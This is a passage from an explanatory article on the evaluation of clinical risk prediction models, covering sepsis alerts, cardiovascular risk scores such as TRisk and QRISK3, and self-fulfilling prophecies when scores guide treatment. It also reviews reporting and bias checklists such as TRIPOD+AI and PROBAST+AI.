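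All of these calculations assume that finding the cancer earlier helps people live longer. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Pancreatic Cancer* reviewed 13 screening studies with 1,317 participants, nearly all of whom had a family history or genetic risk. None reported whether screening reduced deaths.

The evidence for combining a risk score with a scan is better in breast cancer. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which an AI model identified high-risk women among those with a normal mammogram. The rate of "early detection failure" in women who then had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate in those who did not. The model used images rather than health records, and earlier detection may not reduce deaths, but the trial supports the idea of using a score to choose who gets a more expensive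 test.

### A new sepsis score every 15 minutes

Hospital software can update a risk score every few minutes, which gives it many more chances to be wrong than a screening programme that might score people once a year. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Neither version of it is a transformer. The first, from 2018, is a form of logistic regression, and the second, from 2022, uses decision trees. Both score each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score is not a probability, and each hospital chooses the level that triggers an alarm.

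*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. The researchers defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) with worsening organ function. In each system, they set the alarm level so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

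| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, one result per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC, every prediction, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Alerts to check per true case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 on every measure at every site. But the score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few.

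At Michigan, where its specificity was 83%, the model flagged roughly 6,100 visits in four months, or about 51 a day. The patient developed sepsis in about seven of those 51.

The AUROC also depends on which patients are in the test. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham without showing staff the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. People who went home from the emergency department accounted for 68% of the visits, and very few of them had sepsis.

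### Counting patients or counting predictions

The first and third rows of the table show two ways of counting the same scores. In an invented example, Anna develops sepsis 40 hours after admission, and her score crosses the alarm level at hours 4, 16, 31 and 38. Ben's score never crosses it, and he goes home after five hours.

A patient-level analysis gives each person one result. For Anna, researchers take the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, which includes the alarm at hour 38. For Ben, they take the highest score of his whole stay. By this measure, the model classifies both patients correctly and has no false alarms. In a prediction-level analysis, researchers check whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours. Only the last of Anna's four alarms is correct, so the positive predictive value is 25%, which matches what her nurse would have experienced.

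*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model again ran silently.

| | One result per patient | Every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms per true alarm | 6 | 24 |

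The patient-level method makes the model look better than it is for three reasons. Researchers can choose the right eight hours for Anna only because they know when she became ill, which nobody knew at the time. They also discard her earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis have little time to trigger a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

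The size of the fall in AUROC is less certain. It fell by 0.04 to 0.07 in the four-system study and from 0.89 to 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Tuttle and colleagues used a version of the model that Epic had not adjusted to local patients, while the other two teams used adjusted versions. Tuttle's team also calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they compared patients at the same stage of their stay. If the other teams pooled all hours, their AUROCs could be higher partly because the models gave higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common. In Boston, 72% of cases began within 12 hours.

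The predictive value of a single prediction varied much less between studies. It was 4% in Boston and 3% to 5% in the four systems with a 12-hour window. This value matters more than the AUROC to a hospital planning its staffing.

Counting every prediction can be too harsh, though. Anna's alarm at hour 31 counts as false because sepsis began nine hours later, but a doctor could have made good use of it. A score that stays high for six hours also produces 24 positive predictions, but a sensible system would not raise 24 alarms. Hospitals usually mute alerts for a while after the first.

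Muting can block correct alarms. If Anna's alarm at hour 31 mutes the system for eight hours, the correct alarm at hour 38 never sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, which blocked the alarms closest to onset. Wong and colleagues found that the same rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

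### Whether doctors had already acted

An alarm before the official onset of sepsis can still come too late to help. Doctors who suspect sepsis order cultures, antibiotics and a blood lactate test, which indicates how well oxygen is reaching the tissues. If the model uses these orders as input, its alarm can reflect only what the doctor already suspects.

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model seems to have relied partly on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before sepsis, but 0.47 for those made before treatment began. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggests in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that some of the data the model uses encode the clinician's suspicion. Epic responded that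 other organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients.

In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in two Houston emergency departments. Version 1 of the model raised an alert in 2,253 visits with sepsis, but in half of them the alert came only after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

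Version 2 does better. When Wong and colleagues moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For patients the model flagged before the doctors' first order, the median lead was 7.1 hours in Michigan, 3.4 in Oregon, 3.2 at MetroHealth and 1.4 at Emory. These medians leave out the patients whom doctors recognised first, so the typical lead across all sepsis patients is shorter.

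At Mass General Brigham, the model performed as well before cultures and antibiotics as it did overall, but before the first lactate order, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A lactate order is often an early sign that a doctor is worried, so this result is hard to reconcile with Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance did not drop significantly before doctors recognised sepsis.

The official onset time may itself be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The median warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before onset, so clinicians like these would often have acted before the alarm. But signs of sepsis are easier to notice in a written case than on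 a busy ward, so the survey may overstate how early clinicians act in practice.

### How clinicians respond to alarms

Staff who see mostly false alarms have good reason to start ignoring them. Tuttle and colleagues think 24 false alarms for every true one would probably be unsustainable in routine care. At that rate, a nurse who takes five minutes to check each alarm would spend about two hours for each true case. Alerts about illnesses doctors already know about also contribute to alert fatigue, according to Ostermayer and colleagues.

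The opposite risk is that a doctor trusts the alarm too much. In Michigan, 87% of flagged visits did not involve sepsis, so giving antibiotics to every flagged patient would mean treating about seven people unnecessarily for each person with sepsis. Over-reliance can also make the model look better than it is, because cultures and antibiotics are part of the definition of sepsis. A doctor who orders them because of an alarm may turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since the alarms were live during their study, but they found no significant change in how often sepsis was recorded, which suggests the effect was small.

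A low score can reassure doctors when it shouldn't. At the threshold Wong and colleagues chose, the model misses 40% of the cases it can score. It gives no reliable score in the first hour, before a blood count is available, and 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan began in that period. With those cases included, the model flagged about 42% of all sepsis cases there. In Houston, version 1 of the model gave no alert in 3,180 of 5,433 visits with sepsis.

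A model can miss many cases and still have a high negative predictive value if few patients have the disease. The value was 98% in Michigan, but about 96% of all the patients in the analysis did not have sepsis, so a patient below the alarm level still had a 2% risk, about half the average. In the pancreatic cancer example, the people the model does not flag also have half the average risk, and they include half of all the cancers. A patient with jaundice needs a scan regardless of the score.

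None of these sepsis studies measured how often doctors ignored a correct alarm, treated a patient because of a false one, or withheld treatment because a score was low. To find out, researchers would have to record what staff saw and what they did next, and compare this with what similar staff did without the score.

### Evidence that alarms can help

Faster treatment is the most consistent benefit of sepsis alerts. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reviews studies of these alerts and finds that they mainly improve measures of care such as the time to antibiotics, with less clear effects on patients' outcomes. Speed plausibly matters, because research cited by Dutta and colleagues found that each hour's delay in treatment was associated with 4% higher mortality.

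A few studies report fewer deaths. Dutta and colleagues describe one in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the Epic model. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a mortality rate 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert from another system, TREWS, within three hours, though nobody randomised how quickly they responded.

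The 44% figure comes from comparing the hospital before and after the change, using billing codes to identify sepsis. An alert can lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the recorded death rate without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sepsis patients in a year, of whom 100 die. With the alert, staff diagnose another 500 mild cases, of whom 10 die. Those 10 would have died without the alert too, but under a different diagnosis. The recorded death rate falls from 10% to 7.3% (110 of 1,500), although the same patients die.

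## Using a risk score to choose treatment

A doctor who uses a risk score to choose treatment needs to know how much the treatment would lower the patient's risk. Most risk models don't estimate this. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- **Risk under usual care** is the probability of the event for patients with a given record, under whatever treatment such patients received in the data.
- **Risk if untreated** is the probability if nobody with that record started the treatment during the prediction window.
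- **Treatment effect** is the risk if untreated minus the risk if treated.

Take two invented patients and a drug that prevents heart attacks:

| | Tom | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year risk if untreated | 30% | 12% |
| Ten-year risk if treated | 28% | 6% |
| Treatment effect | 2 points | 6 points |
| Share of similar patients who took the drug | 50% | 80% |
| Risk under usual care | 29% | 7.2% |

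Tom's risk is much higher than Maria's, but most of it comes from a cause that the drug does not affect. Treating 100 people like Tom prevents two heart attacks, while treating 100 people like Maria prevents six. A perfectly calibrated model of usual care gives Tom a risk of 29% and Maria a risk of 7.2%, so a clinic that treats everyone with a risk above 10% would treat only Tom.

Shmatko and colleagues call medical decision-making an obvious application of models like Delphi-2M. In his post for VVSOR, van de Wiel objects that such decisions need a model of what a treatment would do, which is much harder to build and must be specific to each disease.

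### TRisk in three million patients

In *Refined selection of individuals for preventive cardiovascular disease treatment*, Rao, Li and colleagues (2024) make a strong claim for using a transformer in treatment decisions. They used TRisk, the survival transformer that also predicted deaths in heart failure, to estimate the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease, stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). The data came from about 3 million adults in England aged 25 to 84 with no cardiovascular disease or statin prescription at the index date. They trained the model on patients from 291 general practices and tested it on 747,076 patients from 98 others.

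TRisk used every coded diagnosis, drug, test and procedure up to the index date and reached a C-index of 0.910, compared with 0.831 for QRISK3. DeepSurv, a neural network that used only QRISK3's inputs, reached 0.846, so most of the gain comes from the fuller record, the transformer or both. The study can't separate their effects because it didn't test a simpler method on the full record.

QRISK3 also had a disadvantage that it would not have in a clinic. Total cholesterol was missing for 73% of patients and blood pressure for 39%, so the researchers had to estimate the missing values, whereas a doctor doing a heart check would measure both.

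These are the results per 1,000 people:

| Who gets treatment | People flagged | Events among them | Events among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 45 | 0 |
| QRISK3 of 10% or more | 272 | 36 | 9 |
| TRisk of 10% or more | 216 | 39 | 5 |
| QRISK3 of 15% or more | 187 | 29 | 15 |
| TRisk of 15% or more | 178 | 37 | 8 |

UK guidance recommends treatment at a risk of 10%. Rao and colleagues compare QRISK3 at that threshold with TRisk at 15%. TRisk flags 178 people, 35% fewer than the 272 QRISK3 flags, and the group it flags includes 37 events, compared with 36 for QRISK3. The researchers conclude that TRisk could reduce the number of people treated by about a third while preventing at least as many events.

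Part of the reduction comes from the higher threshold. When both models use a 10% threshold, TRisk flags 21% fewer people. When both use 15%, it flags only 5% fewer but finds eight more events.

### Thresholds and net benefit

A treatment threshold implies a judgement about how much unnecessary treatment is acceptable. Let B be the good done by treating someone who would otherwise have the event, and H the harm of treating someone who would not, including side effects and cost. Treating a person with risk p is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. At the threshold t the two are equal, so:

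H ÷ B = t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 10% means that treating nine people unnecessarily is acceptable in order to treat one person who would have had the event. At 15%, the acceptable number falls to just under six.

Net benefit uses the same ratio to combine useful and unnecessary treatment in one number:

net benefit = (flagged people with the event ÷ everyone) − (flagged people without it ÷ everyone) × t ÷ (1 − t)

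At a 10% threshold, QRISK3 flags 36 people with an event and 236 without for every 1,000 people assessed, so its net benefit per 1,000 is 36 − 236 ÷ 9, or 9.8. TRisk's is 39 − 177 ÷ 9, or 19.3. Treating everyone has a net benefit of −61, compared with 0 for treating nobody. In Rao and colleagues' own calculation, which allows for censoring, TRisk had the higher net benefit at all the relevant thresholds.

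The formula uses the same B for every person who would have the event, so a model would score as well for finding people like Tom, whom the drug hardly helps, as for finding people like Maria.

### What "preventing as many events" assumes

Rao and colleagues estimated the number of prevented events rather than observing it. They counted events among the people each model flagged and assumed that treatment would prevent the same share in both groups. If a drug prevents 25% of events, treating the people flagged by QRISK3 would prevent 9.0 events per 1,000 people, and treating those flagged by TRisk would prevent 9.3. If the drug prevents only 20% of events in the TRisk group, that group's figure drops to 7.4, below the 9.0 for QRISK3.

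The assumption has some support from randomised trials, cited by Rao and colleagues, in which statins and blood pressure drugs reduced risk by a similar proportion whatever the patient's age, sex, blood pressure or cholesterol. However, those trials did not choose patients by TRisk score. An earlier model of the same type associated iron deficiency anaemia and drugs for chronic lung disease with heart failure. If TRisk relies on similar codes, some of its high scores may reflect risks that a statin does little to reduce.

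The counts in the table also ignore censoring. Median follow-up was only 2.5 years, so 45 events per 1,000 people is well below the ten-year total. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* estimated a ten-year risk of 9.15%, about twice as high, in another large sample from the same research database. The 38 people per 1,000 with a TRisk score between 10% and 15% had only about two recorded events, or 5%. Censoring lowers the event counts for both models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the counts themselves. But with such short follow-up, the comparison mostly tests which model finds people who will have an event soon, and TRisk can use codes from the days before the index date.

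The team fine-tuned TRisk for people with diabetes and tested it on 14,518 patients. Using TRisk with a 10% risk threshold would mean treating 24% fewer people than under the older policy of treating all of them, and would miss 2 of the 117 events per 1,000 patients. UK guidance has since changed to recommend QRISK3 at the 10% threshold for these patients too. Per 1,000 patients, QRISK3 flags 866 and misses three events, while TRisk flags 757 and misses two, so TRisk would reduce the number treated by 13% compared with current guidance.

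A trial could randomly assign some practices to use TRisk with a 15% treatment threshold and others to use QRISK3 with a 10% threshold, then count heart attacks, strokes and side effects. It would show whether doctors follow the score, whether patients take the drugs and whether the drugs work as well in the people TRisk selects. It would also measure what happens to people who would have received treatment under QRISK3 but not under TRisk.

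### Statins started during follow-up

Rao and colleagues excluded people already taking statins but ignored statins that patients started later. The developers of QRISK3 did the same. *Prediction meets causal inference* calls this the "ignore treatment" strategy and explains that the resulting score applies only where similar patients start treatment at a similar rate. A patient deciding whether to take a statin needs to know their risk without one, which is higher than the score suggests if statins work. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their model may underestimate risk for this reason.

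For statins, the error from ignoring later use seems modest. In *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, 5.7% of nearly 3 million patients started a statin during follow-up. The usual kind of model slightly underestimated risk among patients who did not start one, so a predicted 10% should have been about 11%. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* assumed that statins reduce risk by 25%. It found that allowing for later use raised predicted risks most at ages 60 to 70, but the practical effect was limited.

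The share of patients who start statins varies, though. It was about 20% in *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*, which estimated how long each person would have gone without an event if they had not taken statins and used those times to calculate net benefit. The same correction would improve the comparison between TRisk and QRISK3. Without it, the error could be larger for TRisk, because a full record contains more clues about whom a doctor is about to treat.

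Ending follow-up when a patient starts a statin does not solve the problem. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) points out that this assumes starting treatment is unrelated to risk, but doctors prescribe statins because they think the risk is high.

### How treatment makes sick patients look safe

The error can be much larger when most high-risk patients receive an effective treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients have a severe warning sign and an untreated risk of 20%. Doctors treat 900 of them, which lowers their risk to 8%, so the group's average risk in the data is 9.2%. Another 1,000 patients have a milder sign, a risk of 12% and no treatment. A model trained on these data will predict a lower risk for the patients with the severe sign. If a hospital then treats only people with a predicted risk above 10%, it will stop treating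 those patients, and their risk will return to 20%.

Adding treatment to the model's inputs does not fix this. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem using models based on 4 million UK patients and an invented patient, Jane, who is 65 and has type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model predicts that her ten-year cardiovascular risk is 17.7% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 15.3% if she doesn't. The drugs appear harmful because doctors give them to people who are already at higher risk.

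The team then fixed the drugs' effect at the value found in trials. Jane's risk became 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without them. But if the drugs have lowered her blood pressure to 120 by her next visit, this version counts their benefit twice, once for the prescription and once for the lower reading, and her estimated risk on treatment falls to about 11%, which is too low. The team solved this by continuing to use her blood pressure from before treatment, which gives 13.0% with the drugs and 17.5% without them at both visits.

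Another version starts with an ordinary risk model and then applies known effects of changing blood pressure, cholesterol and weight. Jane's predicted risk is 16.9%, which falls to 10.7% if drugs lower her blood pressure to 120 and to 12.6% if she takes a statin. A transformer could supply the starting risk here, but the treatment effects would have to come from another source. When Sperrin and colleagues tried to estimate them from the same patient records, their estimates were in the wrong direction, probably because the records did not capture some differences between treated and untreated patients.

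The same problem affects simulated futures. A user could add a statin prescription to a patient's record and compare Comet's simulations with and without it. The difference would reflect both the effect of statins and the differences between people who receive them and people who don't. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that simulate patients over time. It treats forecasting and comparing treatments as separate abilities that each need their own evidence, and reports that most studies so far are retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

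### A kidney score and newer drugs

A score can also become misleading if treatment improves after it is developed. The International IgA Nephropathy Prediction Tool estimates the risk of serious kidney decline in people with IgA nephropathy, a disease in which an antibody builds up in the kidneys. It is a Cox model from 2019, and half the patients in its training data had their biopsy in 2006 or earlier.

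*Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on 677 patients in Beijing who had received newer drugs. Their five-year risk was 9.8%, but the tool's predictions at biopsy were off by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the version, and were mostly too high. Its AUROC was about 0.74, compared with about 0.82 in the original study. The tool has inputs only for older drugs, and entering the newer ones in those fields barely helped.

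Shen and colleagues conclude that the new drugs improve patients' outcomes and that the tool needs updating. Randomised trials cited in the paper support the benefit of several of the drugs, but patient selection could also explain part of the gap. Patients started the new drugs a median of 1.4 years after their biopsy and needed at least 12 months of kidney measurements after starting them to be included. Someone whose kidneys failed six months after the biopsy would rarely qualify, so the group has too few early events. The timing of events fits this explanation. At most 66 of the 190 serious declines in kidney function occurred in the first five years, although median follow-up was only 4.8 years.

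The team also tested a version of the tool that makes its prediction one or two years after the biopsy. This version also overestimated risk, but many patients had still not started a new drug by then. A fairer test would follow patients from the day they started the drug and compare them with similar patients who did not take it.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Once doctors act on a score, its accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from end-stage cancer. A hospital gives every patient radiotherapy to relieve symptoms but wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival.

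Fast-growing tumours shorten life, but they also respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers, the example works like this:

| | Patients | Survivors if treated | Survivors if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Before the hospital uses the model, all 200 patients receive radiotherapy, 100 survive six months and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Once the hospital uses the model, only the patients with slow-growing tumours receive radiotherapy, and 80 of the 200 survive six months. The gap in survival between these patients and the rest is now wider, so the AUROC rises to 0.71. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC would think the model was working better, even though 20 more patients die.

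The prediction is self-fulfilling because patients with fast-growing tumours do badly partly as a result of their low score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting with one yes/no patient characteristic, one treatment and one outcome. They assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that they now treat only people on one side of a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, a change in the AUROC does show whether the model helped or harmed patients, but its meaning depends on the earlier policy:

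| Who receives treatment now | Doctors used to treat everyone | Doctors used to treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm |
| Patients with the highest risk | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit |

A successful prevention programme belongs in the bottom right cell. If nobody took statins before, and the high-risk group now takes them and has its risk halved, that group becomes harder to distinguish from everyone else and the model's AUROC falls. Withdrawing the model because of this fall would harm patients.

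Using a model to choose treatment also changes its calibration. If a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients under the old policy, and they then receive a treatment that halves that risk, only 10% of them have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only for patients whom the treatment does not affect, so a model that stays calibrated is useless for choosing treatment.

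Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that real care rarely fits their assumptions. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others, and they don't follow a threshold exactly. "Harm" in the proof also refers only to the predicted outcome, so sparing patients the side effects of radiotherapy does not count as a benefit. The table is therefore an unreliable way to monitor a real model, and the team recommends randomised trials instead. But the example still shows that a high AUROC after a model is introduced is not evidence that the model is safe.

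The danger of self-fulfilling harm is greatest when hospitals use a score to withhold an effective treatment from people with a poor outlook, and smaller when they use it to offer treatment to people at high risk. In the second case, using the score can harm patients without lowering its AUROC only if the treatment makes some of them worse.

### Retraining on data the score has changed

Acting on a score also changes the data for the next version of the model. Suppose a group of patients has an untreated risk of 20%, and a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15%:

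1. The first version learns a risk of 20% from old records. The hospital treats the group, and their risk drops to 10%.
2. The second version learns a risk of 10% from the new records. The hospital stops treating the group, and their risk returns to 20%.
3. The third version learns a risk of 20%, and the cycle starts again.

Recalibration can cause the same error without retraining. A hospital that sees half as many events as predicted might halve all its predictions, which would put this group below the threshold even though the treatment was working.

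In the radiotherapy example, retraining makes the mistake permanent. In the new records, 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, down from 40%, so the retrained model predicts a lower chance of survival for these patients, and the hospital has even less reason to treat them.

Scores also affect which tests patients have. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical decisions as a feedback system, in which risk estimates influence treatment and both influence what clinicians measure and when. If a high score for kidney disease leads to more blood tests, doctors will find more mild kidney disease in people with high scores. A model retrained on these results will then estimate an even higher risk for them, although their kidneys are no worse.

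To limit these errors, a hospital can record each score, whether staff saw it and what treatment followed. Developers can then try to estimate patients' risk under a different treatment policy. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) describes methods for fitting and testing models that do this, using cardiovascular risk without statins as its example. These methods need records that show why doctors treated some patients and not others. They also can't estimate untreated risk for a group in which everyone received treatment.

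### When treating by risk works

Doctors have long used risk scores to choose preventive treatment, and there is a good argument for doing so. If a drug reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, then:

treatment effect = risk if untreated × relative reduction

If a treatment reduces everyone's relative risk by 25%, a person with an untreated risk of 20% gains five percentage points and a person with a risk of 4% gains one. Ranking people by untreated risk then also ranks them by benefit. Research led by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that prescribing blood pressure drugs by overall cardiovascular risk, rather than by blood pressure, could prevent an extra 85,000 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the UK over ten years. The total prevented would be a third higher than under the recommendations at the time.

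The argument depends on three conditions. The treatment has to reduce risk by a similar proportion at all levels of risk, as trials suggest statins and blood pressure drugs do. The score has to reflect risk without the treatment, or at least rank people in the same order. Side effects have to be mild, or unrelated to the predicted risk. This last condition can fail in frail patients, who may have a high risk of both heart attack and harm from a drug. Doctors can estimate some of these harms separately, and researchers at the University of Oxford (2026) have developed a calculator for the risk of serious muscle disorders in people eligible for statins.

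Even in prevention, the relative reduction may vary. In SPRINT, a large trial, intensive blood pressure control reduced cardiovascular risk by about 25%, with no significant differences between demographic groups. *The High-benefit Approach* proposes choosing patients by estimated benefit instead of risk, and describes a later analysis of the trial in which the effect among Black participants depended on whether they lived alone. Differences found after a trial has ended are often due to chance, so this one would need confirmation before doctors used it to decide whom to treat.

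For a statin, a well-calibrated score of untreated risk is therefore a reasonable guide to treatment. This reasoning fails for the radiotherapy patients, because its relative benefit depends on how fast the tumour is growing. It is also doubtful in intensive care, where the patients most likely to die may include many whom no treatment can save.

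## Studies needed before and after a model goes live

Nearly all the results so far come from past records, which show how well a model would have predicted events but not whether patients do better when staff use its scores. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review of models for choosing heart rhythm drugs, sets out six stages of evidence. Researchers develop the model on past records, test it on later patients and at other hospitals, and run it on live data without showing anyone the output. They then study how clinicians use it, run a randomised trial, and monitor it in routine use.

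### A question fixed in advance

Before the first test, researchers should write down the prediction window, the gap, the ages covered, and how they will treat deaths and patients who leave early. A team that tries three windows, two gaps, three age ranges and two ways of handling death has run 36 versions of the same test. If chance moves each AUROC by about 0.02, the best of 36 independent results will be about 0.04 too high. The excess would be smaller in practice because the versions share patients, but the choice of window and gap can itself raise the AUROC.

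If a team publishes its protocol before seeing any results, readers can check that the reported analysis is the planned one. The plan itself can still be flawed, for example if it counts everyone who moves away as healthy.

### Reporting checklists and tools for judging bias

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list what researchers should report about any clinical prediction model, in 27 items with 52 parts. They state that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide a tool for that purpose, with 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. The numbers below refer to the items and questions themselves:

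| Topic | TRIPOD+AI: what to report | PROBAST+AI: what to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction window | 8a: the outcome and its time horizon | 3.4: whether the interval between predictors and outcome was appropriate |
| Follow-up | 5b: when follow-up ended; 20a and 20b: how long it lasted | No separate question |
| Censoring | No item in the main checklist; item 11 covers missing data | 4.3: whether the analysis handled missing or censored data appropriately |
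| Inputs at the index date | 9b: how and when staff measured each predictor | 2.4: whether the predictors were available when the model was meant to be used |
| Who is included | 6b: eligibility criteria | 1.3: whether exclusions left a representative group |
| Treatment | 6c: treatments received and how the analysis handled them | No separate question |
| Death as a competing event | No item | No question |

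A well-reported study can still be biased. Researchers can satisfy items 18c and 18d by stating that they had no protocol and did not register the study. The MIMIC-IV study that dropped event-free patients with short follow-up disclosed this rule, but the rule still made the ten-year outcomes look far too common. An assessor using PROBAST+AI should answer "no" to question 4.3 for that study.

The gaps in the table also matter because a paper on ten-year dementia risk could cover every item in the main TRIPOD+AI checklist without explaining how the analysis treated people who died. PROBAST+AI uses "leakage" in a narrow sense, for development data getting into the test data (question 4.5). Diagnosis codes backdated to the start of an admission come under question 2.4.

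Moons and colleagues assess how a model was built separately from how it was tested, because a model's quality does not determine whether its test is trustworthy. Answering "no" to one question does not automatically mean a high risk of bias, so the overall rating depends partly on the assessor's judgement.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist for the first studies in which clinicians use an AI system with real patients. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such frameworks, the checklist focuses mainly on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Item III covers the protocol and registration. Item 2a covers the medical condition, current practice and intended patients, and item 2b covers the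 intended users and the system's place in their work. To be useful for a risk score, the answer to item 2 must include the prediction window, because a doctor would use a two-day risk and a two-year risk at different points in a patient's care.

### Later patients and other hospitals

A test on later patients shows whether a model still works after treatment and coding have changed. He and colleagues ran this test on their transformer, which predicts blood clots in people with cancer. They also found little correlation between the predicted risk and the time until the clot, which they take as a sign that timing introduced little bias. External validation tests the model on patients from another place. Both tests use records that researchers extracted after late results and corrected codes had been added.

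Many published models lack the studies needed before deployment. Alizadehasl, Abdi Bastami and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, reviewed 67 reports on models for people who have a heart valve replaced through a catheter. Only 18 reports included a test on later patients or at another centre. Calibration or a related measure of accuracy was reported in 23, and ten included an analysis of net benefit.

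The average AUROC for predicting death was 0.79, but it varied between groups of studies:

| Studies compared | AUROC of first group | AUROC of second group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on later patients or elsewhere / tested on the developers' own data | 0.754 | 0.814 | 0.30 |
| Inputs from before the procedure only / later inputs as well | 0.767 | 0.866 | 0.08 |
| Low or unclear risk of bias / high risk of bias | 0.747 | 0.895 | 0.0009 |

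The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, because the mortality analysis had only 20 independent groups of patients. The row also compares different models rather than the same model in two places. One model in the review allows a direct comparison. It predicted death within 30 days with a concordance of 0.79 in the German registry used to develop it and 0.75 in a Swiss registry.

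The third row is statistically much stronger, although only five of the mortality studies had a high risk of bias. The reviewers ignored the AUROC when they rated bias, so they did not simply penalise impressive results.

A hospital choosing a model should pay more attention to the review's 95% prediction interval for AUROC, 0.48 to 0.94, than to the average of 0.79. The interval estimates the range of AUROCs plausible in a comparable new setting. At the low end of that range, the model would rank the hospital's patients no better than chance.

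The results for older people with cancer are worse. The Luxembourg Institute of Health's *New LIH study identifies major gaps in survival and mortality prediction models* (2026) describes a review in *The Lancet* of 250 models that predict survival or death in patients aged 65 and over. All 250 had a high risk of bias, mainly because of poor handling of continuous measurements, poor selection of predictors and insufficient validation. More than half also left out important factors such as other illnesses, nutrition or cognitive function.

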